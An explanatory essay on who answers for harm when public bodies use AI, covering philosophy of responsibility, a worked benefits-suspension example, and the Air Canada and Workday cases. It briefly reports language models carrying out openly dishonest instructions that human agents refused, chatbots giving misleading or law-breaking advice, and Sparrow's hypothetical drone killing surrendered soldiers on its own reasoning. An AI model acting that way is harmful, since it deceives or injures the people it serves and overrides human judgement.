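# Who is responsible when AI makes public decisions

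## What does it mean to be responsible for a decision?

Public authorities make decisions about individual people, such as who receives a benefit, who owes a debt, which family a child-welfare worker visits and who gets a permit. They now leave part of this work to software, and increasingly to artificial intelligence (AI), a loose label for anything from a scoring formula to a program that writes letters. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. With decision support, a system recommends, scores or drafts, and an official formally decides. Supporters expect faster and more consistent administration. Critics fear that when a decision is wrong, officials will blame a system that parliaments can't question and courts can't fine, and nobody will answer for the harm.

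Whether that fear is sound depends on what "responsible" means. The word has several meanings, and people often switch between them within an argument.

### Five things called responsibility

To illustrate the different meanings of "responsible", the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety, but he insisted that the winter storms were responsible for the wreck. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning sane, and a court held him legally responsible for the loss of life. In the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, Johnson sorts Hart's uses into role, cause, liability and mental capacity, and adds blameworthiness, which depends on the others. A slightly different list is more useful for public decisions: causing an outcome, deserving blame for it,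 having to give reasons for it, being legally liable for it, and holding an office with duties.

Causing an outcome is the weakest of these, since even a storm or faulty code can do it. *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame.

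Blameworthiness means deserving blame for an outcome, usually because the person could have foreseen it and acted differently. Johnson gives the example of a bank's night guard who lets a burglar in by forgetting to check a door.

Answerability is the duty and ability to give the reasons for a decision to those it affects. It comes before blame, and a person can be answerable without being to blame. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, imagines a driver who has damaged someone's parked car. The owner should not blame the driver straight away, since the driver may have swerved to avoid a child. But the owner can demand an explanation, and can criticise a driver who shrugs and walks off. Duff adds that in ordinary moral life people must answer even for harm they cause by innocent accident. By the same reasoning, an agency that stops someone's income by mistake owes that person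 an explanation, even if no one there did wrong.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or face punishment, and it too can exist without blame. A company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Duff thinks it unjust to convict people of crimes when they are not to blame, and contrasts offences that allow this with the rule in Britain's Food Safety Act 1990. Under that Act, the person in charge of a shop that sells unsafe food must answer for it in court, but escapes conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions.

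A person can also be responsible for a decision because of the office they hold. In Britain, ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do, including mistakes they had no hand in. The House of Lords Constitution Committee, in *The accountability of civil servants* (2012), gives the example of a minister who had to answer for junior tax officials' loss of a disc with confidential information on 25 million people. Lord Carrington resigned as foreign secretary in 1982 over the Foreign Office's failure to foresee the invasion of the Falkland Islands, although the prime minister had not asked him to go. The textbook case is the resignation of the agriculture minister Thomas Dugdale in 1954 over his officials' handling of land at Crichel Down, but accounts of his involvement differ. According to the Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability*, Dugdale knew nothing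 of what his officials had done, while the Constitution Committee reports that he had taken a personal part in the dealings. Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, argues that public responsibility of this kind rests on the authority and power of the office, not on the physical or mental capacities of whoever holds it.

An office-holder's duty to explain has little effect unless someone can demand the explanation. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament or an agency and a court. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability; for example, an agency can publish its error rates every month even if nobody is assigned to read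 them.

British politicians have disagreed about whether these distinctions matter. Lord Howard, a former home secretary, told the Constitution Committee that ministers are accountable for everything in their departments but not responsible for all of it. The committee rejected the distinction and praised a convention that it said "leaves no gaps". The two positions are closer than they look, because the committee cared about who must answer to Parliament and Howard cared about who deserves blame. A constitution can settle the first question by naming someone, but no convention can settle the second in advance.

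### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what they did, and they must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing and what might result. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these conditions through Hart back to Aristotle. Duff gives the example of a visitor who knocks over a Ming vase. The visitor is not to blame if a running child shoved them into it, because they lacked control, or if someone had just put the vase behind the door they were opening, because they could not have known it was there.

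The knowledge condition is harder to define. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. Some philosophers hold that John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that exactly that kind of event might follow. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. Many writers ask only whether he could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

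Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John mistook the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the booklet explaining it, most philosophers would blame him for not knowing. A minority argue that he is to blame for his ignorance only if he understood that he was doing something wrong when he threw the booklet away. If they are right, people are rarely to blame, whether or not they use computers, so the argument gives no special reason to worry about AI.

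### Why states delegate

Delegation means giving another person, body or system the power to decide, while keeping some duty for the result. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, Müller and Bergman, 2003) describes parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation from voters to parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, from the cabinet to individual ministers, and from ministers to civil servants. A decision about one person's benefit depends on a similar chain. A statute sets the conditions, a minister sets policy and priorities, an agency writes the procedures, and a caseworker applies them to the person.

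One reason for delegating decisions is the size of government. The MP Margaret Hodge told the Constitution Committee that the Home Office had 28 civil servants when the convention of ministerial responsibility took shape, and 34,000 by the time of the committee's inquiry. Another reason is expertise. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that the US Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely to do the work of its agencies, which would undermine its purpose as a representative body. But an agency knows more than those who oversee it and may drift from the purpose they gave it, so American law limits delegation. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and must be explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. Courts check that the agency gave its true reasons and considered the evidence, even where the judges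 could not work out the right technical answer themselves.

Officials at every level keep some discretion, which the Council of Europe describes as latitude to pick the most appropriate of "several legally admissible decisions". A caseworker has discretion, for example, if they may either suspend a payment or first telephone to ask for a missing document. If a programmer codes the software to suspend payment whenever a document is missing, the choice moves from the caseworker to the programmer, who has made it in advance for every claimant.

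Technocracy goes further than delegation. According to *Technocracy* (2025), an encyclopedia entry, the California engineer William Henry Smyth is said to have coined the word in 1919 to mean "rule by technicians". People now use it mostly for administration by experts on supposedly neutral technical grounds, with central banks as the standard example. In the debate about AI, it means that technical expertise or technical systems, rather than elected or answerable people, settle public questions. Asking an engineer whether a bridge will hold is delegation, but letting the engineer also decide which town deserves a bridge is closer to technocracy. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how AI can blur this line through "values laundering", in which a system appears to resolve a trade-off between competing values neutrally and so hides the fact that somebody made a choice.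 Technocratic delegation still has serious defenders.

### What kind of system

The term "AI" is too broad for assigning responsibility, because systems differ in how far anyone can trace a result back to a human choice. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five types of system, two of which are forms of statistical scoring.

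In the oldest type of system, people write every rule and the software applies them. The platforms that Florida, Texas and California have used to determine eligibility for benefits work this way. They typically failed because a rule was miscoded or distorted the policy. An investigator can in principle find the faulty rule, though thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to understand.

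A statistical scoring system derives its rules from past data. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that weights known facts about a case and turns the total into a probability. Auditors can read the weights, so Rystrøm and colleagues call the tool a glass-box system. They call a model a black box when even experts cannot usefully inspect its logic, so auditors can only test its behaviour from outside. Amazon trained such a model on ten years of job applications and later scrapped it. The model had come to mark down CVs that mentioned women's colleges, and no single rule contained the bias.

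Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text, and public bodies mostly get them from outside companies and adapt them. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which is built on such models, gave business owners advice that would have led them to break the law, such as telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Control over the chatbot is split between the company that trained the model and the city that deployed it. Language models also complicate answerability, because they can give fluent explanations that don't match how they produced their output.

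An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Estonia is upgrading Bürokratt, originally a chatbot with hand-written rules, so that it can query government databases on its own initiative, and eventually plans to have it coordinate the agents of different public bodies. With such a system, there may be no single moment of decision for an official to review, so oversight has to happen while the agent is running.

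### Six hundred people nobody chose

Suppose an agency pays benefits to 100,000 people. It buys a scoring model, ranks every claimant by the estimated risk that they are not entitled to benefits, and suspends payments to the 2,000 with the highest scores until they prove they are entitled. The agency stopped 1,400 of these payments correctly, but the other 600 people (30%) were entitled all along.

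Nobody at the agency picked the 600 claimants who were wrongly suspended, or could have predicted who they would be, but the number should not surprise anyone there. Before the launch, staff could have run the model on last year's closed cases and counted how many of the highest-scoring 2% turned out to be entitled. If that test gave 30%, this year's claimants resemble last year's, and the errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that the number of wrongful suspensions will fall between about 560 and 640.

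Somebody also chose to draw the line at 2,000. If only 20% of the top 1,000 were entitled, a line drawn there would have meant 800 correct suspensions and 200 wrongful ones. Moving it to 2,000 adds 600 correct suspensions and 400 wrongful ones. No statistical method can determine whether the additional correct suspensions justify the additional wrongful ones. That depends on how bad it is for a household to go without income for some weeks, compared with the public money lost if the agency waits.

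The choices that led to the 600 were spread over several people and bodies:

| Who | What they chose | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | To let the agency suspend payments first and leave claimants to prove their case afterwards | That some entitled people would go without income in the meantime |
| Agency manager | To use the score, to draw the line at 2,000, and to suspend before checking | The 30% error rate, from a test on old cases |
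| Vendor | The training data, what exactly the model predicts, and which accuracy figures to show the agency | How often high scorers in the test data were entitled |
| Caseworker | Whether to open a file before confirming a suspension, if the workload allowed it | What was in that one file, though perhaps not the overall error rate |

Loi and Spielkamp, in *Towards accountability in the use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, count distributed responsibility of this sort as a form of "imperfect delegation", which makes it harder to hold people accountable. It is still possible, because the shares of responsibility are unequal. The manager had control over the line and could have known what harm it would do. A manager who had seen the test expected entitled people to lose their payments, which is enough even on the demanding view of foresight, where one must expect exactly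 the kind of event that occurs. The demanding and looser views differ only over later consequences. If one of the 600 is evicted, a manager who never thought of evictions may not be responsible for that on the demanding view, but would be on the looser one. A manager who never ordered a test is in the same position as John with his booklet.

None of this proves that the manager deserves blame. Every large policy produces errors that someone could have forecast, and a hundred caseworkers with no software would also suspend some people wrongly. Duff describes three ways people can respond to an accusation. They can justify what they did by arguing that it was right in the circumstances, excuse it by admitting that it was wrong but not their fault, or deny that it was their doing. The manager may have a good justification if the losses were large, the agency corrected its mistakes within days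 and no better method was available. Ignorance is a poor excuse because the test was so easy to run.

"The system did it" is a denial, and it is false as an account of the 600, because a person decided that 2,000 people would lose their payments and that checking would come later. It is closer to the truth about one particular suspension, because the manager chose the policy but not that outcome. A claimant who asks why the agency suspended her in particular may find that nobody considered her case and that the only reason on file is a score. The denial also becomes more plausible as systems become harder to test in advance. If no trial run could have revealed what a system would do, its owner may lack the knowledge that blame requires, even for the policy. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should be responsible but no one meets the conditions for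 responsibility.

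## How can treating AI as an independent agent leave no one responsible?

Suppose one of the 600 entitled claimants calls the agency to ask who stopped her payments. The caseworker says that the system selected her and that caseworkers can't change a score. The manager says the agency uses a specialist product and doesn't pick individuals. The vendor says it only supplies software and the agency decides what to do with the results. Each answer is partly true, so the claimant can end up with no one to talk to even though nobody has lied.

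Critics argue that once people start to describe a system as deciding rather than calculating, those who built it, bought it and switched it on can present themselves as bystanders who regret a mistake but didn't make it. The person affected is then left with only the system, which she cannot question or sue. In government, an official who doesn't regard a decision as their own also has little reason to fix whatever caused an error, so the agency may repeat it with the next claimant.

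Answerability and accountability are lost here, though not necessarily blame. The claimant has no practical way to reach the manager who set the cutoff at 2,000 cases, and no forum makes the manager come forward.

### Rule by nobody, before AI

Much of this complaint is older than AI. In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", a system of offices in which citizens can hold no person or group responsible. She thought it was in one respect worse than ordinary tyranny, because a tyrant can be asked to answer for what he does, even if he refuses, while citizens under a bureaucracy have no one to ask.

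Arendt still held individual officials responsible. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, she rejected the excuse that he had been a cog in a machine. A criminal court tries individuals, so it treats even the cogs as human beings. Whether an organisation appears to be ruled by nobody therefore depends partly on who has the power to question its staff. A citizen at the counter may see no one to hold responsible, but a judge can summon staff by name.

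Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, added a technical reason why asking how a decision was made may not produce an answer. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he observed that many programmers had patched and extended large programs over the years, until no one understood them as a whole. Organisations kept using these programs because they could no longer work without them, so no one could state the criteria behind a decision, and the criteria became very hard to change.

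Weizenbaum also described how, during the secret American bombing of Cambodia, people in the Pentagon set up its computers to turn true strike reports into false ones, and senior officials who read the output believed it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later complained of having become a slave to "these damned computers", but people had chosen to falsify the reports. In Weizenbaum's first case, where nobody understands the program, someone has to rebuild or replace it. When somebody is hiding behind the program, as in the Pentagon, an investigator has to find out who gave the instructions.

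The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum sorted such cases in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which names four barriers to holding people to account:

- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that no one's share seems large enough to answer for. Nissenbaum's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all had some part in the accidents.
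- **Bugs.** If everyone accepts that software always contains errors, a harmful error starts to look like bad weather.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** Staff blame the computer because it stands between them and the result, and because customers find the explanation believable.
- **Ownership without liability.** Software companies claim full property rights in their programs while their licences disclaim responsibility for what the programs do.

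Only the scapegoat barrier involves treating the computer as an agent. The others would remain even if every official always described computers as tools that people use. Nissenbaum therefore proposed practical remedies, including clear professional standards, which a court can use to judge whether an error was careless, and strict liability, which would make producers pay for harm whether or not they were at fault.

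Responsibility can also disappear without a computer. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that stops the reaction of the people affected by a decision from reaching anyone who could change it. In 1999, for example, KLM airline staff at Schiphol airport put 440 ground squirrels through an industrial shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a policy, and whoever wrote it had not considered live squirrels. Davies's rule is that people are accountable for a decision to the extent that they can change it. By that rule, a caseworker who cannot change a score is not accountable for it.

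Organisations sometimes have good reasons to create an accountability sink, an arrangement in which no individual can be held responsible for a decision. A fixed rule protects caseworkers from bribes and threats, and it protects claimants from caseworkers' moods. The rule does harm when the agency also removes any way to complain about the rule itself.

### What the idea of AI adds

Files and policies can already hide the people who decide, but Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, and the economist Glen Weyl think AI adds an ideology. In *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (2020), an essay for the magazine WIRED, they argued that "artificial intelligence" names a belief rather than a particular set of algorithms. The belief is that systems designed by a small technical elite can and should become independent of people and eventually replace them. Lanier and Weyl compared it to technocracy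 and centrally planned socialism, whose supporters also thought it desirable or inevitable that systems built by experts would take over most human judgement.

The essay was mainly about competition with China and who profits from data, but its argument also applies to responsibility. A language model depends on the millions of people who wrote the text it learned from and on the company that chose how to train it. Crediting the result to "the AI" leaves all of them out. Lanier had made the point more bluntly in *The Myth Of AI*, where he drew a comparison to workers who build pyramids for a deity but in practice serve an elite.

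Lanier and Weyl also called the replacement of human judgement a mirage. That claim has held up poorly, since software already suspends benefits and rejects applications without a person looking at the case. Their argument about responsibility still holds, because a company can own a system and profit from it even if nobody there makes the individual decisions.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are less like intelligent agents than like markets, bureaucracies or print, because they reorganise information that people have produced. People find it hard to think about things on that scale, so they imagine an agent, just as they talk of what "the market" wants. The comparison fits a chatbot better than it fits a system like Estonia's Bürokratt, which is meant to act on its own initiative. But it suggests that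 even if no one is obviously responsible now, that can change. Print and markets also spread responsibility over many people, and societies responded with libel law, deposit insurance and financial regulators, all of which, the paper points out, took sustained effort to establish.

Lanier returned to the subject in January 2026, in a recorded debate with Ben Goertzel, chief executive of the AI company SingularityNET (Salmon, 2026, *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control*). Lanier said he did not care how autonomous an AI system was, because "some human has to be responsible for what it does". He argued that law and society assume the people in them are real, and that a society that assigned responsibility to technology would undo itself. Goertzel answered that it is "a choice to recognise AI as an autonomous, intelligence agent". He argued that the old rules cannot last forever,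 and that autonomy will not undo civilisation if people write the next rules wisely. He also called it stupid to privilege the human species morally over other complex self-organising systems.

Lanier was arguing about who must answer when something goes wrong, while Goertzel was mainly arguing about what standing AI systems deserve, and a society could accept much of both views. Human employees are autonomous agents with moral standing, yet their employer must generally pay for harm they do in the course of their work. Recognising AI as an agent becomes dangerous only if it releases everyone else from responsibility, and Goertzel, at least in the reported exchange, did not explain how the new rules would prevent that.

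Lanier's position also has a gap, because a rule that some human must always be responsible does not determine which one. A legislature could satisfy that rule by making the most junior employee responsible, even if that employee had no control over the system.

### Leo XIV on judgments no one answers for

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on AI, Leo XIV shares Lanier's worry but starts from the distribution of power. In paragraphs 92 to 96 he discusses what his predecessor Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. Technocracy originally meant rule by technicians, but this paradigm doesn't require any engineer to hold office. A benefits agency would fit the description if its managers judged every reform by the cost per claim and ignored the effect on claimants.

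Leo holds that AI can serve human development but can also speed up this tendency. He notes that large companies, not states, often control the platforms, data and computing power. When a few hold such power, it tends to become opaque and escape public oversight. He proposes testing this power against the principles of Catholic social teaching, including human dignity, the common good and subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller communities can do for themselves. In practice, this means asking whether digital systems let people participate, protect the vulnerable and give fair access to opportunities.

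Paragraphs 102 to 107 concern decisions about individuals, such as those on jobs, credit and access to public services. In paragraph 103, the passage closest to Arendt, Leo warns against giving an algorithm the power to select who is worthy "without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment". He thinks political responsibility is then lost along with empathy, and the exclusion of vulnerable people looks objective, which makes it hard to challenge.

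In paragraph 104 Leo denies that the objectivity is real, because every technical tool embodies choices about what it measures, what it ignores and how it classifies people. If people's choices are built into every system, then somebody is responsible for its judgments. This can be reconciled with the previous paragraph if the problem there is a lack of accountability, where people made the choices but nobody requires them to come forward.

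The remedy in paragraph 105 fits that reading. Leo wants responsibility defined at every stage, from design to use, so that people can identify who must justify a decision, monitor it and repair the harm. In paragraph 106 he adds legal frameworks, independent oversight and a political system "that does not abdicate its responsibility", and defends slower adoption where these are missing. In paragraph 107 he discusses alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. He objects that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality, and asks for open debate about the values involved.

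This argument depends on facts about institutions, not on Leo's separate claim that AI has no conscience, and the encyclical offers few such facts. Leo describes a danger but gives no example of it happening. He also leaves open which body should demand an explanation, and having such a body is half of accountability as Bovens defines it. Courts have begun to fill that role and to provide examples, though so far mostly in cases against companies.

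### Two companies with opposite defences

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly indicated that passengers could apply for the reduction after booking. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket, and the airline refused the refund. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares.

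The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, that required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", as quoted in Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*.

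Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and did not explain why. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the passage in which Rivers sets out this defence. Rivers concluded that it "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and he called the submission remarkable. Commentators often attribute that idea to the airline. The airline's own argument was odder, because taken literally it would also have covered a human employee at a ticket desk. Air Canada gave no evidence about who had built the chatbot or how it worked, so the tribunal never had to consider a serious argument for machine independence. The decision does not bind other courts and shows only that a weak version of the argument failed quickly.

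The American company Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, has taken the reverse position, denying that its software decides anything. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers using Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

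Workday replied that federal discrimination law does not cover it because a software vendor is not an employer. At a hearing, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who buy it don't know this. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Lin wrote in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that if the law did not cover the vendor either, it appeared that no party would be liable.

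This gap in liability would come from reading the statute to cover the employer, which in the example doesn't know what the vendor is doing, but not the vendor, which does. The software's independence does not create the gap. Lin avoided it by relying on the wording of the statutes, which count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. A company can be such an agent when employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Lin found nothing in the law that distinguishes delegating that function to an automated agent from delegating it to a live human one.

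Lin compared Workday's case to an older one in which an outside administrator calculated retirement benefits from tables that gave women less. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations. Lin's reasoning uses the word "agent" to widen responsibility. The agent that must answer is Workday, a company with money and lawyers, and a legal agent acts on behalf of someone else.

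Workday has also described its product to buyers as a system that acts, but to a court as a tool that its users control. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which let Mobley notify other applicants over forty of the age claim, Lin recorded Workday's statement that it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants' likelihood of success. Lin compared this with the company's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and with a feature that rates an applicant's match with a job as strong, good, fair or low. The complaint also quotes the website on "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

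On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on a later version of the complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood quote the order in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act must depend on its customers' liability. Lin rejected this and, following a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, wrote that Workday "is directly liable" for its own part in activities that the act regulates. At this stage, it was enough for the plaintiffs to allege that Workday designed, maintained and controlled the tools from its California headquarters, even though many applicants lived elsewhere.

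Lin also let a disability claim proceed, which alleges that the software uses signs such as medical leave as stand-ins for illness. But Lin dismissed one plaintiff's claim that she faced discrimination as an Asian American, and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures for its own hiring. The plaintiffs had added both without permission.

Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stressed that the ruling was not a finding that Workday discriminated. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". In November it asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues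 that for most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says that applicants report the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

*Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) treats the Air Canada and Workday defences as the same move, in which an institution attributes a decision to the system or to a human, whichever lets it deny having made the decision itself. This describes the incentive well, but the two defences are not equally false. Air Canada's claim that the chatbot was responsible could not have been true in any sense that helped Moffatt, because a chatbot has no money to pay compensation. Workday's claim that the employer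 decided may well be true of an employer that never turned the scoring on. Checking this requires records of which features ran, on whom and with what result. A public agency that buys a scoring tool can use either defence, so a claimant needs such records there too.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

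### Does the wording cause the evasion?

Experiments can directly test whether putting a machine between people and the results of their actions makes them behave worse. Lawsuits can't, because they only show how organisations argue once someone has sued them.

Nils Köbis and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025. In the basic task, people saw the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it by writing explicit rules for each roll, choosing the data it would learn from, or turning a dial between accuracy and profit.

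About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who delegated using explicit rules and only 12 to 16% of those who used the dial. The result held whether delegation was optional or compulsory. Everyone who turned the dial towards profit could foresee what would follow, but they did not have to type an instruction to lie.

In another part of the research, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. They did not consistently ask the model to cheat more than they asked the person. Most human agents refused fully dishonest instructions, while the models mostly carried them out. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about how current systems behave. The findings about the participants' own behaviour are more likely to hold over time. They suggest that vague instructions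 encourage dishonesty, and that people may not need to believe the machine is independent for this to happen.

In *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019), Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel tested whether people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a computer rather than another person. They used a version of the dictator game, in which some players divide money with others who have no say. Two players made the decision jointly, and the second was either a human or a computer. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no effect on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on what they chose. The experiment should have had some chance of detecting such an effect if it existed, but a null result in one laboratory game cannot rule out a small effect, or a larger one among officials who use the same system for years.

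*Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), a laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, found that decision-makers could escape punishment for a harmful outcome more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. Together with the null result, this suggests that delegating to a machine may protect people from punishment without making them feel any less responsible. Officials could then have a reason to prefer a machine even if they still felt responsible for the outcome. This reading is tentative, because it combines two small games with different rules and neither study tested it.

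None of these experiments varied the words used to describe AI. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, did. Readers were given descriptions of a system that had helped to produce a picture, some presenting it as a tool and others as an agent. The wording changed how human-like the system seemed, and with it how readers divided credit and responsibility among the people involved. So describing AI as an agent can itself affect how an audience assigns responsibility, at least when the audience knows little else about the case.

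For organisations, calling AI an independent agent looks more like a convenient way to deny responsibility than the reason they deny it. Air Canada's defence would have applied equally to human staff, Workday's depends on denying that its software is an agent, and the shredding at Schiphol involved no software. A judge can set the wording aside and ask who performed which function, but a claimant told by letter that "the system has determined" her case usually can't, and she may never learn that a manager chose the number 2,000.

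## Can a learning system cause harm for which no human is to blame?

The manager who suspended 2,000 claimants could have measured the error rate beforehand on old cases. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps usually have a harder situation in mind, in which a system keeps changing after its makers release it and no test on old cases would show what it will do.

### Matthias and the learning lift

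Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. A manual tells the user what a machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argued that learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument can be put in six steps:

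1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some machines keep learning while they work, so their behaviour depends on what they meet after release.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what such a machine does in a particular case.
4. So if the machine does harm in that case, neither of them deserves blame for it.
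5. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. So there will be more and more harms for which no person deserves blame.

One of his examples is a group of lifts in an office tower that learns by trial and error to reduce waiting times. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it might learn to leave idle lifts there, which it then has to unlearn when the conference ends. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will approach the minimum, but can't predict who will have a long wait on a given day. Such errors are not defects, since the system can't learn without trying things that turn out badly.

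A benefits office could use the same method to order its queue of applications. Suppose the system tries different orders and keeps those that shorten the average wait, which falls from 30 days to 22. The system also learns that applications with foreign documents take staff longer, so it keeps moving them back, and one family waits five months. Nobody wrote a rule about foreign documents, and the system did not move these applications back when the office bought it.

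Step 3 is the weak point, because people can be to blame for a risk without knowing whom it will hurt, as with the 600 wrongful suspensions. Handling quick cases first is a well-known way to lower an average wait, so anyone who rewards a system for a low average can work out that slow cases may suffer. The office could have set a maximum wait. Matthias accepted that people can predict a learning machine statistically, but he thought this didn't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular ride. He partly conceded the point in a footnote, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers.

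Another of his examples, a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no pathologist, fits the argument less well. Its programmers designed it to risk false alarms rather than miss cancers, because a missed cancer is worse. They couldn't know which healthy patients would get a frightening diagnosis, but they chose that kind of error on purpose.

Step 2 also leaves out many public systems. A scoring formula like the one in Allegheny stays the same between updates, so an agency can test the version it will use. But a system can be unpredictable even if it doesn't learn while in use. An AI agent working across several government databases may meet combinations of records that nobody tested beforehand, even if its underlying model never changes. Blame depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and learning is only one of the things that can make harm unforeseeable.

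### Sparrow's elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion by ruling out candidates for blame one at a time. In the paper's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned or misidentified them. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but those reasons don't justify it. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

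Sparrow first considered whether the programmers were to blame. If they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army took on that risk. And the more the aircraft learns from experience, the less the programmers determine its choices. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

The commanding officer is a stronger candidate for blame, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepted this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the aircraft chooses its own targets, he thought it unfair to blame the officer for a choice the officer didn't control. He also ruled out blaming the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires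 someone to be responsible for the deaths in it.

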